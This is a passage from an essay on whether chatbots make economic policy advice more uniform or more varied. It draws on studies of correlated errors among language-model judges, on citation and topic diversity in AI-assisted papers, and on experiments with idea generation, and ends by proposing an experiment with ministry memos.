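| Economists | 0.374 | 2.41 | 2.67 |

On these figures, 15 models would be worth about one and a half independent advisers, and asking another hundred models would add almost nothing. But 15 economists would be worth only about two and a half, so the minister would lose the equivalent of less than one independent adviser by replacing them with models.

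Both numbers probably make advisers look more redundant than they are, because they are based on correlations between votes, which can come from shared correct answers as well as shared errors. Suppose each adviser's vote is the right answer plus an independent error. If the right answers have a variance of 1 across statements and the errors a variance of 0.53, any two advisers' votes will have a correlation of $1/1.53\approx 0.65$. That matches the figure for the models, yet the 15 advisers' errors would be independent, so they should count as 15 separate advisers.

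Measuring shared error requires questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

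Even so, agreement between the models carried some information, since they were right 91% of the time when all nine agreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten models judging pairs of answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families and prompt styles did not remove their shared errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that the 32 models were worth about two humans by one measure of error. Replacing some of the most accurate models with weaker ones could improve the panel, because the strongest models tended to duplicate each other. Similarly, a minister who has already heard from many New Keynesians might learn more from a post-Keynesian who is wrong fairly often than from another New Keynesian.

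None of these tests involved economic policy, where there is rarely an agreed answer. Kohli also treats annotators as wrong when they disagree with the majority. The same standard applied to economists would penalise a model for siding with Hein, just as scoring it against a mainstream reference set does.

The effective number also leaves out omission, which no amount of averaging can repair.

### Reasons to expect wider analysis

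Chatbots may widen analysis instead, by making obscure schools easier to consult. An official with half an hour can ask a model for the post-Keynesian case on inflation, the Austrian reply, and the evidence that would decide between them. Without a model, the official would have to find and read several papers, or know an expert to call. In Peterson's terms, AI would then make full samples easier to obtain as well as truncated ones, and the simulation gives no reason to expect a collapse in that case. This argument holds only if the model describes each school faithfully when asked.

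Some evidence from research supports this hope. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked researchers' papers before and after they apparently started using language models, and compared them with papers by similar researchers who hadn't. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four months newer and slightly less well known. A separate comparison of visits to a preprint archive found that after Bing added a chatbot, visitors from Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to visitors from Google.

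More attention to books could help minority schools, but the increase in book citations wasn't statistically significant in the social science archive, where a change among economists would most likely appear. Kusumegi and colleagues also can't establish that the models caused the change in citations. A researcher might start using a chatbot because they have moved into an unfamiliar subject, and that move would itself change their references. Nor does a less-cited paper necessarily come from a minority school, since it may be an ordinary New Keynesian one.

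Policy analysts also thought fairly alike before chatbots existed, largely because they learned economics from similar departments and textbooks. *RAG Collapse* notes that writers who rely on the same top Google results already recycle the same material. If everyone in a ministry would have recommended higher interest rates anyway, a model that gives the same advice doesn't make the ministry's analysis more uniform, and one that adds a paragraph on MMT makes it more varied.

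Convergence can also be an improvement. If 15 ministries learn from a chatbot that raising interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, their views become more alike and less confused. Variety is worth protecting only where a dissenting view might be right or raises an objection that improves the majority's case.

Nobody can always tell in advance which questions those are. Before 2008, a model trained on the leading macroeconomic journals would have given most governments reassuring advice about a crash like the one that followed. Those governments were largely reassured already, so the model would have made a Minskyan objection either rarer or easier to find. We can't tell which from the theoretical arguments.

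### What people write before and after AI

Large studies of scientific papers have found mixed results. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, though scientists who used AI published more and received more citations. The most likely cause of the narrowing is that AI draws scientists to problems with plenty of data. Most of the AI in the study predated language models and served more as a research tool than as a source of opinions, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

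Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change in trend after 2022 in 2.5 million papers from five fields. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as diverse as before. Computer science had been narrowing for years, and this seemed to slow slightly. Most of the apparent sharp narrowing in the health and life sciences disappeared when the researchers filtered out standard passages about matters such as licences and authors' contributions. The study did not include economics. Its measure compares the vocabulary of papers, so it might not distinguish a New Keynesian paper on inflation from a post-Keynesian one that uses mostly the same words.

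Studies that estimate how much of each paper AI wrote find subtler changes. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) found that papers whose text looked more AI-written cited a wider range of fields, but this association was only about a third as strong in 2024 as in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the measure partly captures a style of writing. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that AI-assisted papers kept closer to the centre of their topics. This might mean that authors explained more clearly where their work belongs, or that papers were becoming less distinctive.

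Experiments are better at showing cause. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people first came up with an idea and then refined it with a model. The researchers measured how far each idea was from the average of everyone's initial ideas, on a scale based on meaning:

| What the model did | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Led the process | −0.09 |
| Made suggestions | −0.03 |
| Asked questions | +0.07 |

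The same technology therefore made people's ideas more alike or more varied, depending on how they used it. A ministry that lets a model draft the policy options might end up with more uniform advice, while one that has it question officials about their own drafts might not. Distance from the average is only a rough measure of whether minority schools are represented, since an odd idea can be far from the average without belonging to any school.

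The language people use may also matter. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models playing writers whose first language wasn't English produced more varied metaphors when they wrote in those writers' first languages. If the same is true of economic advice, which would be easy to test, officials in Brasília might get a wider range of advice in Portuguese than in English.

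No study has yet compared policy proposals from before and after AI. Such a study would have to examine the whole set of proposals as well as each one. Suppose that 30 officials write memos about 8% inflation. Without a model, each memo presents one school, but together the memos include all five. With a model, every memo presents the same three schools. A study that reported only the average memo's breadth would find an improvement, even though the ministry's range had shrunk from five schools to three.

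Researchers could randomly assign ministry officials to write memos alone, with a search engine or with a model, and have adherents of each school judge whether the memos state its views correctly. Some of the questions should concern policies already under way, whose effects will be known within a year or two, so that researchers can check whether any convergence helped the ministry. It helped if the views that disappeared led to worse predictions than those that remained, and was a loss if they led to equally good ones.

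Governments are already creating a rougher version of this experiment. In Civil Service World's *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*, British officials complain that some departments license tools that others don't allow. In Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*, the share who say so is 57% at the science ministry but only about 22% at the tax and welfare departments. Departments differ in many other ways, so comparing them directly would mislead. It would be more informative to compare each department's policy papers from before and after it got a tool, using departments still waiting for one as a control, provided the government let researchers read the papers.
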